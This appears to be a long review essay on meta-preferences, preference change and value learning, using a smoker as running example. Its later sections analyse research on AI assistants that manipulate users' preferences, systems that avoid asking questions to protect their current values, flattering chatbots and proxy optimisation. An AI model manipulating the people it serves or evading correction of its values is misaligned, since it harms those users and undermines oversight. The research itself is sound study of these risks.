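The relativity axiom separates preferences about preferences from preferences about outcomes. It rules out every choice from one menu being better than every choice from another, because a person who ranked choices that way would just want what was on the first menu. Ji gives the example of an investor who wants a partner who cares about money. One candidate took $10 when the alternative was nothing, and another took $20 when the alternative was $30. The second got more money, but the first made the better choice. The axiom also implies that all choices from one-item menus are equally good, because taking the only option available reveals no preference.

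Ji proves that the axioms hold exactly when the value of an act of choosing has the form

V(x, A) = v(x) − v(r(A)).

Here v is a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function for the person's ideal ranking, and r(A) is a reference option from the menu. A positive value suggests pride and a negative one suggests guilt. The menus include gambles between their options, so the reference may be a gamble too. For instance, when a child has to say which parent they like better, tossing a coin neither pleases nor offends either parent.

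Suppose a smoker's ideal utilities are 1 for having nothing, 0.6 for nicotine gum and 0 for a cigarette. The values then depend on the smoker's reference:

| Act of choosing | Reference is the best option | Reference is the worst option |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, when a cigarette is on offer | 0 | 1 |
| A cigarette, when nothing is the alternative | −1 | 0 |
| Gum, when a cigarette is the alternative | 0 | 0.6 |
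| Gum, when nothing is the alternative | −0.4 | 0 |
| Nothing, with no alternative | 0 | 0 |

Ji calls the first attitude paternalism, because a smoker who has it can feel guilt but not pride, and so loses nothing by having no choice. The opposite attitude is libertarianism. A system that tried to maximise this value would hide cigarettes from the paternalistic smoker, but would keep one within reach of the libertarian smoker if it expected them to refuse it.

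People can also fall between these extremes. In one of Ji's examples, someone who expects to be selfish is proud of dividing money fairly with another person. If we add a division to the menu that gives both people more, it becomes the obvious choice and the pride may vanish. The best act of choosing may therefore be from a menu that leaves out the best outcome.

The theorem is useful for value learning because it shows that a complete record of these rankings would reveal the person's ideal ranking of outcomes and how high a standard they apply to each menu. But it assumes completeness and independence, and there is little support for thinking people want these for themselves. It also leaves out much of the smoker's problem. In the basic model, the person cares only about acts of choosing and not about outcomes, though Ji adds preferences about outcomes in an extension. And a smoker who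 refuses every cigarette while still craving them is doing as well as the model can represent, but the unwilling smoker also wanted the craving to stop.

Ji proposes a way to test the axioms without asking people about their feelings. In a dictator game, one player divides money and the other has to accept the result. If the second player can choose the first after seeing how the candidates divided money in earlier games, their ranking of the candidates is a ranking of preferences. The test would show whether people's rankings of preferences obey the axioms, but not whether people have preferences about their own preferences, since the second player may only want the money.

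### Adding expected utility

Neither of Pivato's models measures how strongly a type prefers one thing to another. *Universal Preference Spaces for Expected Utility via a Banach-type Functorial Fixed Point* (Arvanitis, Argyropoulos and Vassilakis, 2025, working paper, Athens University of Economics and Business) adds this measure. It starts with utility functions over outcomes, then takes utility functions over those utility functions, and so on. Adding one more level to the resulting space reproduces the same space. A second version uses sets of utility functions to represent incomplete preferences, and includes the first version as a special case.

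Arvanitis and colleagues limit how steep a utility function can be. The difference in utility between two options can be at most a fixed number λ, which is below 1, times the distance between them. Suppose λ is 0.5 and two ways of valuing cigarettes never differ by more than 0.2. Their utilities at the next level can then differ by at most 0.1. The possible differences therefore shrink from one level to the next, which is the condition for convergence applied in a new setting.

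At any one level, this limit excludes few preferences, because multiplying a utility function by a small positive number doesn't change the choices it represents. The limit matters if the numbers are meant to be comparable across levels, as Armstrong's weights are. The model then assumes that people feel less strongly at higher levels, which nobody has shown.

The Athens space is also the same whatever outcomes people were originally choosing between. Arvanitis and colleagues can build it from a single outcome, where the only utility functions are constants such as 0.2 and 0.7. These all represent the same preference, since there is nothing to choose between, but the next level ranks them as if they were different. So the space is better understood as a catalogue of utility functions than of preferences, and a designer would still have to connect it to real outcomes such as smoking cigarettes.

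### From single possibilities to sets of them

All these models assume that people can compare fully described options. Ordinary meta-preferences are vaguer. For example, "I would rather be an abstainer" covers many possible lives, some happy and some miserable. Logicians call each complete possibility a world and treat a statement as the set of worlds in which it is true. A preference lifting is a rule that turns a ranking of worlds into a ranking of sets of worlds.

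Suppose a smoker scores the ways in which each kind of life might turn out:

| Kind of life | Worst case | Best case |
|---|---|---|
| Abstainer | 5 | 5 |
| Moderate smoker | 1 | 9 |
| Carefree smoker | 3 | 3 |

The scores are consistent, but some liftings produce inconsistent rankings from them. One rule counts a life as at least as good as another if at least one of its possible outcomes is at least as good as one of the other's. By that rule, carefree smoking is at least as good as moderate smoking (3 against 1), and moderate smoking is at least as good as abstaining (9 against 5). But carefree smoking is not at least as good as abstaining, so transitivity fails. A stricter rule requires every possible outcome of one life to be at least as good as every possible outcome of the other. Moderate smoking then isn't at least as good as itself, because one of its outcomes scores 1 and another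 scores 9.

Comparing best cases or comparing worst cases keeps the ranking consistent, but the two methods produce different rankings. For example, moderate smoking ranks first by its best case and last by its worst.

Chang (2026), in *Dynamic Preference Logic of Preference Lifting*, proved that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary lifting rule always preserves transitivity. The same is true of reflexivity, the requirement that everything be at least as good as itself. But Chang also identifies a large family of rules that always preserve both properties. A rule belongs to this family if it amounts to a list of tests, each applied to one set at a time, and ranks X at least as high as Y whenever X passes every test that Y passes. Comparing worst cases has this form, with tests such as "nothing here scores below 3". Among the common rules that first-order logic can express, exactly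 those in this form preserve both properties.

A designer can therefore pick a safe rule, but a system that tries to learn a person's own rule may find one that it can't classify. The person's rule may also change with the wording of a question. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people chose between saving 200 of 600 patients for certain and a one-third chance of saving all 600. Most took the certain option when the outcomes were described as lives saved, and the gamble when they were described as deaths. Chang interprets this as a switch from comparing worst cases to comparing best cases, while the ranking of worlds stays the same. Chang proves that no change in that ranking can reproduce a switch between rules that agree about single worlds, so on this reading a system that tracked only the ranking would miss the change.

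Pivato's rule for merging types is also a lifting. It ranks one option strictly above another only if every case of the first is strictly better than every case of the second. Strict preferences don't need reflexivity, since nothing should be strictly better than itself, and the rule preserves transitivity, so it never creates a cycle. But it avoids cycles by discarding any preference that has an exception, so merging three different attitudes to smoking could leave no attitude to smoking.

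## Preferences that change, and systems that change them

Someone who dislikes complex music may still pay for lessons in how to enjoy it. Her choice is hard to explain, because by her present taste, listening to complex music afterwards will be a waste of time, and if she already liked it, she would have no taste to acquire. Takashi Hayashi (2024), in *Meta-preference, endogenous preference formation and dynamic choice*, built a model in which the purchase makes sense and there is a highest price she would pay. Pivato's models do not include time, but Hayashi's represents a person's life as a series of selves, one for each period.

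### Paying to acquire a taste

In each period, the current self ranks combinations of what to consume now, the life that follows, and the preferences to hand to the next self. The next self ranks the same kind of combinations, so preferences include preferences about later preferences. This nesting ends in the last period, when only consumption is left to rank.

Hayashi assumes that each self's ranking is complete, transitive and continuous, and adds two axioms:

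- Current consumption separability: what the person consumes today makes no difference to how they rank later lives and later preferences.
- Dynamic consistency: given the preferences that the next self will have, the current self ranks the lives open to that next self in the same order as the next self does.

He proves that rankings of this kind satisfy the axioms exactly when they have a utility function of the form

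U_θ(c, z, θ′) = W_θ(c, φ_θθ′(U_θ′(z))).

Here θ stands for today's preferences, θ′ for tomorrow's, c for today's consumption, and z for the life from tomorrow on. U_θ′(z) is how good tomorrow's self finds that life. The function φ converts this into today's terms, and W combines the result with today's consumption.

Suppose W adds its two parts. Without lessons, the music student rates today's enjoyment at 10 and expects a later life worth 8, for a total of 18. Lessons reduce today's enjoyment to 7, but her later self, who would love complex music, would rate later life at 15. If today's self counts that 15 as 12, the total is 19, so she takes the lessons. She would give up at most 12 − 8 = 4 units of today's enjoyment for them.

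Her reason is a kind of altruism towards her later self, which Hayashi compares to a parent's concern for a child. She respects that self's own measure of a good life, but she also chooses which later self there will be and how much that self's happiness counts. An observer can't tell from her choices how much it counts, because she would behave the same way if the later self rated life at 12 and she took that number at face value.

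The model assumes dynamic consistency, which many smokers violate. Under this assumption, a smoker who will have a craving tomorrow and prefer to smoke must also prefer today that they smoke tomorrow, given the craving. They can pay today to have different preferences tomorrow. But the model cannot describe someone who expects the craving, plans to resist it, and breaks the plan in the morning, or someone who pays a friend to hide the cigarettes and later pays to get them back.

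The other axiom affects how the model treats habits. Economists usually explain a growing taste for cigarettes by saying that past smoking makes present smoking more enjoyable. In Hayashi's model, smoking today can instead change which preferences the person can pass on to their future self, or how hard it is to pass on different ones.

### Becoming more patient

Hayashi's main application is to people who want to become more patient. A person has wealth a and a discount factor θ between 0 and 1, which is the weight they give to the next period compared with this one. They choose consumption c, next period's wealth a′ and next period's patience θ′ from a set Y(a, θ) of affordable combinations. The value of their position satisfies the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a position today by the value of the best position reachable tomorrow:

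V(a, θ) = max { u(c) + θV(a′, θ′) }, over all (c, a′, θ′) in Y(a, θ).

In a 2020 paper, Hayashi showed that a curve divides the possible starting combinations of wealth and patience. People above the curve invest in becoming more patient, which leads them to save more, which makes further investment in patience worthwhile. People below it let their patience decay, save less and grow poorer. The curve slopes downwards, so more wealth can make up for less patience. Two people who start close together on opposite sides can end up far apart, so a small push across the curve could change the rest of someone's life.

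Part of the reward for patience in this model comes from changing the discount factor used to value a life. A life with a steady utility of 1 a year is worth 10 to someone with a discount factor of 0.9, and 20 to someone with 0.95. The present self compares these totals directly, so it would give something up to become more patient even if every year's utility stayed the same. If each year had a utility of −1, greater patience would lower the value from −10 to −20, and the present self would give something up to become less patient. Adding a constant to every year's utility doesn't affect choices when patience is fixed, but here it can reverse the decision.

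### Choosing a worldview

Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, allow successive selves to disagree. In their theory, people adopt worldviews, which determine how they judge their experiences. When someone considers a new worldview, they rate the action it would lead to by both worldviews, giving the current one's rating weight λ and the new one's weight 1 − λ. Bernheim and colleagues call a low λ mindset flexibility.

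Suppose a smoker's current worldview puts pleasure first and rates smoking at 6 and abstaining at 2. A worldview that puts health first would rate abstaining at 9. Keeping the current worldview is worth 6, and switching is worth 2λ + 9(1 − λ), where λ is the weight the smoker gives to the current worldview's rating. The smoker switches if λ is below 3/7. A slightly less flexible smoker, with the same tastes and options but a λ just above 3/7, keeps smoking.

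The online appendix by Bernheim and colleagues proves that people can also change in stages. In one construction, someone moves from one worldview to a very different one through mixtures with a third worldview between them. The appendix also covers naive people, who wrongly expect to keep whatever worldview they choose next. They can't keep cycling between worldviews, because each switch that changes what they do takes them to a worldview under which they value their favourite action more than they valued their previous favourite under the old one. This is better than endless switching, but it means they move towards whichever worldview is easiest to satisfy.

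The music student and the smoker change their preferences because their later lives will be better by the new standard. MacIntosh (1992), in *Preference-Revision and the Paradoxes of Instrumental Rationality*, argues that a new preference can also be worth adopting because having it serves the old ones. His example is a nuclear power that wants as little harm as possible. If its enemy will attack unless the nuclear power sincerely prefers to retaliate, the nuclear power should come to prefer retaliation for its own sake. If the enemy attacks anyway, the nuclear power retaliates willingly, although this only adds to the harm.

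MacIntosh considers both steps rational, since each follows from the preferences held at the time. He limits the new preference to attackers whom the threat could have deterred. The first self may still hate where the approved steps lead, as with Armstrong's imaginary self who kept becoming more compassionate.

### When a system makes the change

In these models the person chooses the change, but an AI system that serves the person may be able to choose it instead. Imagine an assistant for the unwilling smoker. It can give honest help, such as reminding the smoker of their plans, which the smoker's present preferences rate at 5 a month. Or it can spend a month talking the smoker out of worrying about health. Present preferences rate life under that treatment at 0, but the contented smoker who results would rate it at 10 a month. Over three months, the assistant's choice depends on whose ratings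 it adds up:

| Ratings used | Honest help | Manipulation | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial preferences throughout | 5 + 5 + 5 = 15 | 0 + 0 + 0 = 0 | helps honestly |
| Later preferences throughout | 5 + 5 + 5 = 15 | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | manipulates |
| Preferences at each moment | 5 + 5 + 5 = 15 | 0 + 10 + 10 = 20 | manipulates |

Carroll, Foote and colleagues developed the standard formal treatment of such cases in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). They take the usual model of a system that acts over time to earn reward and let the person's reward function change, partly in response to what the system does. They call a case normatively ambiguous if no course of action is best by all the reward functions the person could come to have. The smoker's case is normatively ambiguous.

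Carroll and colleagues also argue that common training methods resemble the rules in the table. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time use preferences at each moment. Chatbots trained on people's ratings of finished answers roughly use later preferences, which may help explain why they flatter. A system that first learns a model of what someone wants and then optimises it uses initial preferences. These matches are approximate, and Carroll and colleagues state that the matches depend on simplifications.

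Using later preferences gives the system the most freedom to manipulate, because it can ignore the person's earlier objections. It would choose manipulation even if the assistant worked for only one month. If the system instead judges each moment by the preferences held at that moment, the first month's loss counts against manipulation, so it manipulates only if the assistant works for at least three months. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result for simple cases with one irreversible change of preferences. If the average reward after the change is higher than in any life without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will make the change.

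Shortening a system's planning horizon only partly prevents manipulation, because some manipulation is rewarded immediately. For example, a misleading headline gets a click right away but later loses the reader's trust. A system that plans further ahead would avoid it.

Optimising for initial preferences gives the right answer in the table, but it can lock people into those preferences. If the smoker had been content when the system learned their preferences, the system would try to keep them content, even if they later began to worry. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that learns what a user currently endorses and so encourages unhealthy habits of thought he would otherwise have come to question.

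Acting on a person's initial preferences can also change those preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet. An assistant encourages him until he becomes one, and then he hates it. His original preferences imply that the assistant should keep him writing, however miserable he is.

The table also fits the music student. Her present taste might rate simple music at 5 and complex music at 0, while her trained taste would rate complex music at 10. Most people would welcome the lessons and object to the manipulation, but no rule that uses only these ratings can allow one and forbid the other, because the numbers are the same. Carroll and colleagues note that changing the story in their own examples, without changing the mathematics, can likewise make the same influence look desirable.

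They compare eight rules, and none is satisfactory. One uses the preferences the person would have had without the system, so the system can't help anyone improve on those preferences. Another forbids the system to alter the course of a person's preferences, so the system couldn't help a smoker lose a craving. Their own proposal, ParetoUD, allows only actions that are at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person could come to have, including those that only manipulation would create. For example, if a smoker could be manipulated into being content with smoking, and would then find reminders to quit worse than silence, the rule forbids the reminders even though nobody has manipulated the smoker.

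There is better evidence that deployed systems influence people's moods and attitudes than that they influence people's preferences. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, cite an experiment in which Facebook changed the emotions 689,003 users expressed by altering what they saw. They also cite a randomised study in which people who gave up Facebook before the 2018 US election became less polarised and reported greater wellbeing. Neither study tested whether a system had changed which preferences people wanted to have.

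### Asking people how they want to change

The obvious difference between the lessons and the manipulation is that the student wants to change and the smoker doesn't. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) uses this difference to criticise earlier remedies. For one of these remedies, described in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) trained a model to predict how recommendations would change users and penalised changes outside a safe range. They counted as safe, for example, the changes users would have undergone without interference. The critics reply that some users are glad of how a recommender has changed their tastes, and that only their meta-preferences can distinguish a welcome change from an unwelcome one.

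Franklin and colleagues add that wanting the result isn't enough, because people also have preferences about how their preferences form. They call these preference-change preferences. The smoker might want to stop craving cigarettes but refuse to let a system use subliminal messages to do it. On one account they cite, such messages are wrong because the person can't understand where the new preference came from.

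Carroll and colleagues' 2024 model represents these wishes only indirectly, and its authors suggest letting reward functions rate changes from one set of preferences to another. But such a rating is also a preference, and the system may be able to alter it. Suppose the smoker objects to manipulation strongly enough to subtract a further 20 from the value of its first month, and that the manipulation removes both the objection and the worry about health. Judged by the smoker's preferences at each moment, n months of honest help are worth 5n and n months of manipulation are worth 10(n − 1) − 20. Manipulation is therefore worth more if the system plans at least seven months ahead, compared with three without the objection. A stronger objection would raise that threshold, but no finite objection would prevent manipulation if the system planned far enough ahead. If the objection survived the manipulation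 and subtracted 20 every month, manipulation would always be worth less than honest help.

A designer could therefore protect only the preferences about change and let the others develop. For example, the smoker might tell the assistant in January that it may offer information but must not try to influence their mood. If the information changes the smoker's mind about quitting, the assistant follows the new preference. This locks in far fewer preferences than keeping all of January's would.

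But people change their minds about how they want to change. A smoker who told an assistant in January not to nag him about quitting may ask it to start in June. If the assistant obeys such requests, it may have an incentive to bring them about. If it refuses, it overrules the person it serves. The smoker could have said in January how the ban might be lifted, but that is a preference at the next level up, and the assistant would face the same problem if he changed his mind about it.

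Learning such preferences also carries a risk, because information about which kinds of influence a smoker accepts also reveals which kinds they won't resist. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for systems that learn what each user wants, but warns that a system with a detailed model of someone's values and weaknesses could manipulate them far more precisely than advertising can. It could gradually move their preferences in a profitable direction and then appear to be serving them, which the paper calls preference laundering.

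### Removing the incentive

Armstrong had earlier tried to design systems that gain nothing from changing what they learn. The problem in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) is that a system learning its values from people already has some values, which give it a reason to influence what it learns. It could question people when they are tired, ask leading questions, or choose whom to ask. Armstrong's later limit to one-step hypothetical questions would reduce this freedom, but a system could still choose which short questions to ask. *On preference manipulation in reward learning processes* gives the everyday example of an assistant that helps to make dinner and changes what someone wants by remarking on how healthy or popular a dish is.

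Armstrong's main example, which he calls Cake or Death, is about a system that gives equal odds to the theory that only cakes have value and the theory that only deaths do. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask which theory is right. Suppose it has worked out that the answer will be "cake". If it asks, it will bake one cake and value it at 1. If it doesn't ask, it will stay undecided and cause three deaths, which it values at 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. It therefore chooses not to ask. If its options had been three cakes or one death, it would have chosen to ask.

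The system already knows what the answer will be, yet its values don't change until it hears it. Armstrong's first remedy is a condition he calls conservation of expected ethics. For every theory u and action a,

E[P(u is correct | a)] = P(u is correct).

An action may change how likely the system thinks a theory is, but the system can't expect the action to raise or lower that probability on average. A system that knows it will hear "cake" must therefore value cake now. Beliefs about facts already work like this for anyone who updates them by the rules of probability.

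Armstrong found that this condition isn't enough. Suppose the system can make three of one thing or one of the other, but doesn't yet know which is the easy one. It expects to make three of whatever is easy, with an expected value of 1.5. It then learns that if it asks which option is good, the answer will be "the good option is the hard one". Asking would leave it with one item worth 1, so it avoids asking. Yet the chance that cake is good stays at one half on average, so the condition holds. Armstrong therefore requires the equation to hold given any further fact, such as which option is easy. He admits that he doesn't know how to build such a system, and that the stronger condition may be too strict to be useful.

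His other remedy is to cancel any gain from the change. When the system's utility function changes from u to v, it receives

v − E(v if the change happens) + E(u if the change doesn't happen).

With a simplified version of the smoker's numbers, the system expects 5 if it keeps serving the present preferences and 10 if it serves the manipulated ones. After the change it would expect 10 − 10 + 5 = 5, so it gains nothing from the change. Armstrong proves that such a system pursues only u before the change and only v after it, and has no reason of its own to cause or prevent the change.

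This makes preferences about change useful. While the smoker objects to manipulation, the objection is part of u, so the system has a reason to respect it and gains nothing by removing it. If the smoker comes to feel differently without the system's influence, the system adjusts. The forum paper *Static vs dynamic alignment* argues that an AI should follow what people want now, although training is more likely to produce one that follows what they wanted during training. Armstrong's design would follow what people want now without rewarding the system for changing it.

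Indifference has several weaknesses, most of which Armstrong acknowledges. The system would sacrifice anything it might value later for a tiny gain by its present values. If a smoker cared only about tonight, the system would give up everything the smoker would care about tomorrow. The damage would be smaller if the present preferences included the concern for later selves that Hayashi describes. The system also has no reason to protect the mechanism that updates its values, and might build other systems without one. Finally, indifference doesn't protect against changes that don't conflict with present preferences. If a smoker had never thought about being manipulated, the system would have no objection to respect.

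### Constructive Alignment

Kanwal and Tran published *Constructive Alignment* in February 2026, building on Carroll and colleagues' model. They assume that systems will influence people's preferences whatever designers do, so they try to limit the influence rather than eliminate it. They describe a person's preferences as having several levels, from short-term wants and practical goals to identity and abstract values. The system tries to improve the person's wellbeing over time, subject to five limits that Kanwal and Tran call meta-preferences.

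The first is inner coherence, which limits disagreement between the levels:

J = Σₜ γᵗ D(θₜ, sₜ) ≤ ε.

Here θₜ is the person's preferences at time t, and sₜ is their situation and beliefs. D measures how far the levels disagree about what to do, γ can give less weight to distant conflict, and ε is the most conflict the designer will allow. Kanwal and Tran leave the choice of D open but mention Jensen–Shannon divergence as one option. It can range from 0 for levels that would choose alike to 1 for levels that would never choose the same thing.

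Suppose the smoker would choose a cigarette 90% of the time if they acted on their short-term wants and 10% of the time if they acted on their values. D is then about 0.53, and ten equal periods without discounting give a total of 5.3. If ε is 3, the system has to reduce the conflict. It can weaken the craving until both rates are 10%, or weaken the values until both are 90%. D falls to 0 either way, so this limit, like the agreement condition, lets the system make the smoker content with the craving.

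The other limits have to prevent that:

- Reflective endorsement: the person, judging by their final preferences, must not regret too much of what happened.
- Bounded influence: preferences must not move too far or too fast from where they would have gone under some baseline.
- Epistemic integrity: the system must not be expected to increase the factual errors on which preferences depend.
- Empowerment under uncertainty: the less sure the system is about what someone wants, the more it should keep their options open.

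Reflective endorsement can't protect the smoker, because it relies on their later preferences, and a contented smoker might endorse everything that made them content. Epistemic integrity would forbid lies about the health risks, but not selected true remarks like those about the dinner.

Bounded influence offers more protection, but the formula compares the person's average preferences under the system with those under the baseline. Suppose the smoker would have had a craving of strength 50 without the system. A policy that gives them equal odds of a craving of 0 or 100 has the same average, so its measured influence is zero. A designer could correct this by comparing the full range of possible results. Even then, if the measure treats all levels of preference alike, removing the craving may count as much as removing the wish to quit.

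The system could weaken the smoker's own preferences about change by changing the smoker's mind, but it can't weaken these limits that way because the designer sets them. For the same reason, they aren't the smoker's meta-preferences, and a smoker who wants to change faster than the limit allows can't simply consent to faster change. Kanwal and Tran accept that their limits are only one possible set. They also warn that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable when someone's existing preferences reflect harm, as with addiction. For education, they suggest comparing the system with a human tutor. A designer could similarly compare the smoker's assistant with a good counsellor, but would then have to decide how hard a good counsellor may push.

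## What optimisation does to a consistent summary

A system can do harm without changing a smoker's preferences if it summarises them badly and pursues the summary hard enough. Making the summary consistent does not prevent this, because a consistent summary can be maximised but may still be wrong. Sven Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization* that an AI system could obey every axiom of decision theory and still kill everyone. Telling the system to learn people's preferences rather than their utility function changes little, because for people who obey the axioms these are the same task, and the system can still get it wrong.

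### Two readings of one person

Most people's choices fit more than one account of what they want. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a learner that allows for temptation and gave it a record of someone who went to a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. A learner that treats odd choices as random slips infers that the person prefers doughnuts. Their learner gave a 59% probability that the person prefers the café, since people who set out for a café may give in when the doughnuts are close. That probability rises if the learner starts with the assumption that random slips are rare, so it depends on the designer's assumptions as well as on the record.

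Suppose a system has two interpretations of the smoker's preferences. One takes pleasures at face value, and the other gives more weight to what the smoker endorses on reflection. The system can arrange a weekend with friends, or supply a drug that gives lifelong bliss and ends every other interest.

| Option | First reading | Second reading | Sum | Worse score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekend with friends | 10 | 9 | 19 | 9 |
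| Bliss drug | 100 | −20 | 80 | −20 |

A system that adds the scores supplies the drug, while one that ranks options by their worse score arranges the weekend. Both rules produce a complete ranking without cycles, so we can't use consistency to choose between them.

A weak optimiser might never face this choice. If one option in 10,000 is like the drug, a system that considers ten random options has a 0.1% chance of finding one. The chance rises to about 10% with 1,000 options and nearly 100% with 100,000. The two readings are also less likely to agree about such options. Their scores for a weekend are close because both had to fit the smoker's ordinary life, but nothing in that life shows how to score permanent bliss.

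Limited resources make matters worse. Neth analyses a model that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell published in 2020. In his example, the value of a world is its happiness x plus its beauty y. Neither can fall below zero, and resources limit them so that 2ˣ + 2ʸ is at most 20. The system can measure only happiness, so it maximises that. Starting from 3 of each, it might take this route:

| Happiness | Beauty | True value |
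|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

At first the system uses spare resources, and the world improves. After that, it can increase happiness only by giving up beauty, and each further increase takes more beauty than the last. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if such a system reaches its optimum, everything its measure leaves out ends at the lowest possible level. Otherwise the system could still raise its score by giving up more of what the measure leaves out.

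This need not leave people worse off. From a start of 2 and 2, the same system would raise the true value from 4 to 4.25. Neth's condition for harm is that the world already contains something the measure omits, and that losing all of it would be worse than changing nothing. Most lives probably meet this condition, which also makes deleting preferences riskier than it looks. Under Armstrong's 2019 rules, one confident meta-preference can delete a thousand small preferences, and a strong optimiser would then give up whatever they protected for any gain elsewhere.

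### Whether one of the readings is the true one

Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once someone optimises it strongly. For example, dolphins rewarded for each piece of rubbish they bring learn to tear the rubbish into smaller pieces. People usually describe the law as a gap between a measure and the true goal. That description fits the dolphins because everyone agrees that the trainers wanted a clean pool.

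Steiner argues in *Goodhart* that this description, which he calls "Absolute Goodhart", fails for a system that learns human values. It makes value learning look hopeless because it treats the true values as a tiny target and any miss as a disaster. But in his view, preferences are patterns people use to describe one another, so there are no true values to hit, only different accounts of what someone wants. His alternative, "Relative Goodhart", compares these accounts only with each other. Pushing the world to be extremely good by one account then tends to make it bad by others.

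The difference affects how a system should treat the drug. If one reading is true and the system doesn't know which, the −20 might be a mistake, so it makes sense to weight it by the probability that it is right. If both readings are acceptable accounts of the same smoker, the −20 is an objection that no further evidence will remove. Steiner therefore argues that a system doesn't have to combine readings as if they were guesses about a hidden fact.

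Steiner would judge the system by other standards. In his view, it behaves badly if it models people in ways they disapprove of, settles conflicts between readings of their preferences in ways they dislike, or changes the world so much that describing people as having preferences no longer makes sense. The first two standards depend on meta-preferences, which the system also has to learn by modelling people, and Steiner accepts this circularity. He rejects the hope that the stranger possible futures include a paradise people can't yet appreciate. He expects that the idea of a human preference no longer applies in those futures.

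### Whether uncertainty is a cure

Armstrong (2019), in *When Goodharting is optimal*, is much less worried. He imagines a robot standing between two squares. One reward function gives 1 for each turn on the left square, and another gives 1 for each turn on the right. The robot assigns the first function a probability of 50.1% and the second 49.9%, so it goes left and stays there forever. Someone who cared only about the right square would have accepted this rule in advance, if either function was equally likely to come out ahead, even though the result looks like a gross overreaction to a difference of 0.2 percentage points. Walking back and forth would waste turns in the middle.

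Armstrong concludes that we fear such results because we know things about our values that the robot doesn't. He thinks we have little to fear from a system that meets four conditions:

- It weighs all the candidate reward functions by their probability, and doesn't just follow the likeliest.
- The right function is among the candidates, and doesn't lose probability for being complicated.
- All the functions are on a common scale, so that the easiest to satisfy doesn't attract all the effort.
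- If people's values have diminishing returns, the functions do too.

The last condition helps with the drug. If gains count only by their square roots and losses count in full, the weekend scores about 6.2 and the drug scores 10 − 20 = −10. But a stronger drug with a gain of 10,000 and a loss of 20 would score 100 − 20 = 80, which is higher than the weekend's score.

The third condition helps less. If the system rescales each reading so that the worse option gets 0 and the better one gets 1, the weekend and the drug tie when the readings have equal weight. The system would then choose the drug if the first reading had a weight of 50.1%, which is the same situation as the robot's.

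Armstrong shows that even very mild diminishing returns would make the robot visit both squares infinitely often, whatever the probabilities. In his example, another turn on a square that has already had n turns is worth 1/(log n + 1). But if we ignore the walk and any discounting, a robot that is 90% sure of the left square would first go right after about 3,000 turns, and one that is 99% sure would wait about 10⁴² turns. Returns that diminish this slowly give almost no protection to an unlikely reading that is in fact right. A commenter on *When Goodharting is optimal* added that the rate of decline is hard to infer, and that the functions with the slowest decline would dominate an average. Armstrong proposed rescaling those functions too.

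The available options also matter. If the robot can reach a square worth 0.7 by the first function and 0.5 by the second, it prefers this compromise to the left square. If it can reach one worth 1.5 and −0.1, it goes there instead and makes things worse by the second function. Small errors in the probabilities therefore do little damage when good compromises exist, but a lot when the values are directly opposed.

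Armstrong adds in *The low cost of human preference incoherence* that a system loses little by keeping people's quirks and biases. He compares a quirk to a one-off price control on bread. Bakers respond with smaller loaves and more cake, and customers are only slightly worse off. Most people also dislike trading lives against each other, so health services make such trades without any individual having to decide. A powerful system would have even more ways to satisfy a quirk with little loss.

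Armstrong calls this reasoning by weak analogy, and a commenter saw the danger that a system that can get around a bias can also get around a preference. The system might treat the smoker's wish to quit by effort as a quirk, which it could satisfy by secretly giving the smoker medicine and a feeling of effort. The argument supports keeping doubtful preferences in the summary, but it doesn't guarantee that a strong optimiser will respect what people meant by them.

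In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Demski replied to Armstrong's general approach. He argued that if each candidate function is somewhat wrong, their weighted average is probably somewhat wrong too, and may just take more optimisation to fail. Weighting the functions by probability also doesn't ensure that the outcome satisfies each of them to some degree. Suppose ten functions range from 0 to 1 and each has a weight of 10%, but only one is right. An option that scores 0 on the right function and 1 on the other nine averages 0.9, so it beats an option that scores 0.85 on all ten.

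The right function needs a weight above one half to guarantee that the chosen option scores above zero on it. Suppose its weight is 0.6 and every function scores options from 0 to 1. Its favourite option then gets a total of at least 0.6. Any option that beats this can get at most 0.4 from the other functions, so it must score at least a third on the right one. Demski thinks real cases are better than this worst case because plausible functions overlap, but nobody has shown how much they overlap in highly optimised outcomes.

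He also doubted that the right function would be among the candidates. If it isn't, a system that updates by the rules of probability may repeatedly overestimate how good its plans are without correcting itself. Armstrong answered that his procedure defines a person's preferences, so the right function is among the candidates by construction. But this only shifts the objection to the procedure, which may construct the wrong function. His better answer was that people's real values fall steeply when something important is lost, and a system that knows this will avoid sacrificing any of them completely. He agreed that it was unclear whether such information could solve the whole problem.

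The *AISC team report*, from a 2023 project on milder forms of optimisation, is closer to Demski's view. The actions that look best are usually far from those that designers have data about, so the system has to rely on its prior assumptions where they matter most. Demski has the stronger case because, although Armstrong's conditions would probably remove most of the damage, a designer who could meet them would already know which values matter, how fast each one levels off and how to compare them.

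### How a single score hides a cycle

Developers often train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to give each answer a score, and the chatbot learns to produce answers that score highly. The scores usually come from the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the probability of someone preferring A to B is

1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))),

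where r is the score. Equal scores mean a 50% chance for each answer, and a lead of 0.85 means about 70%.

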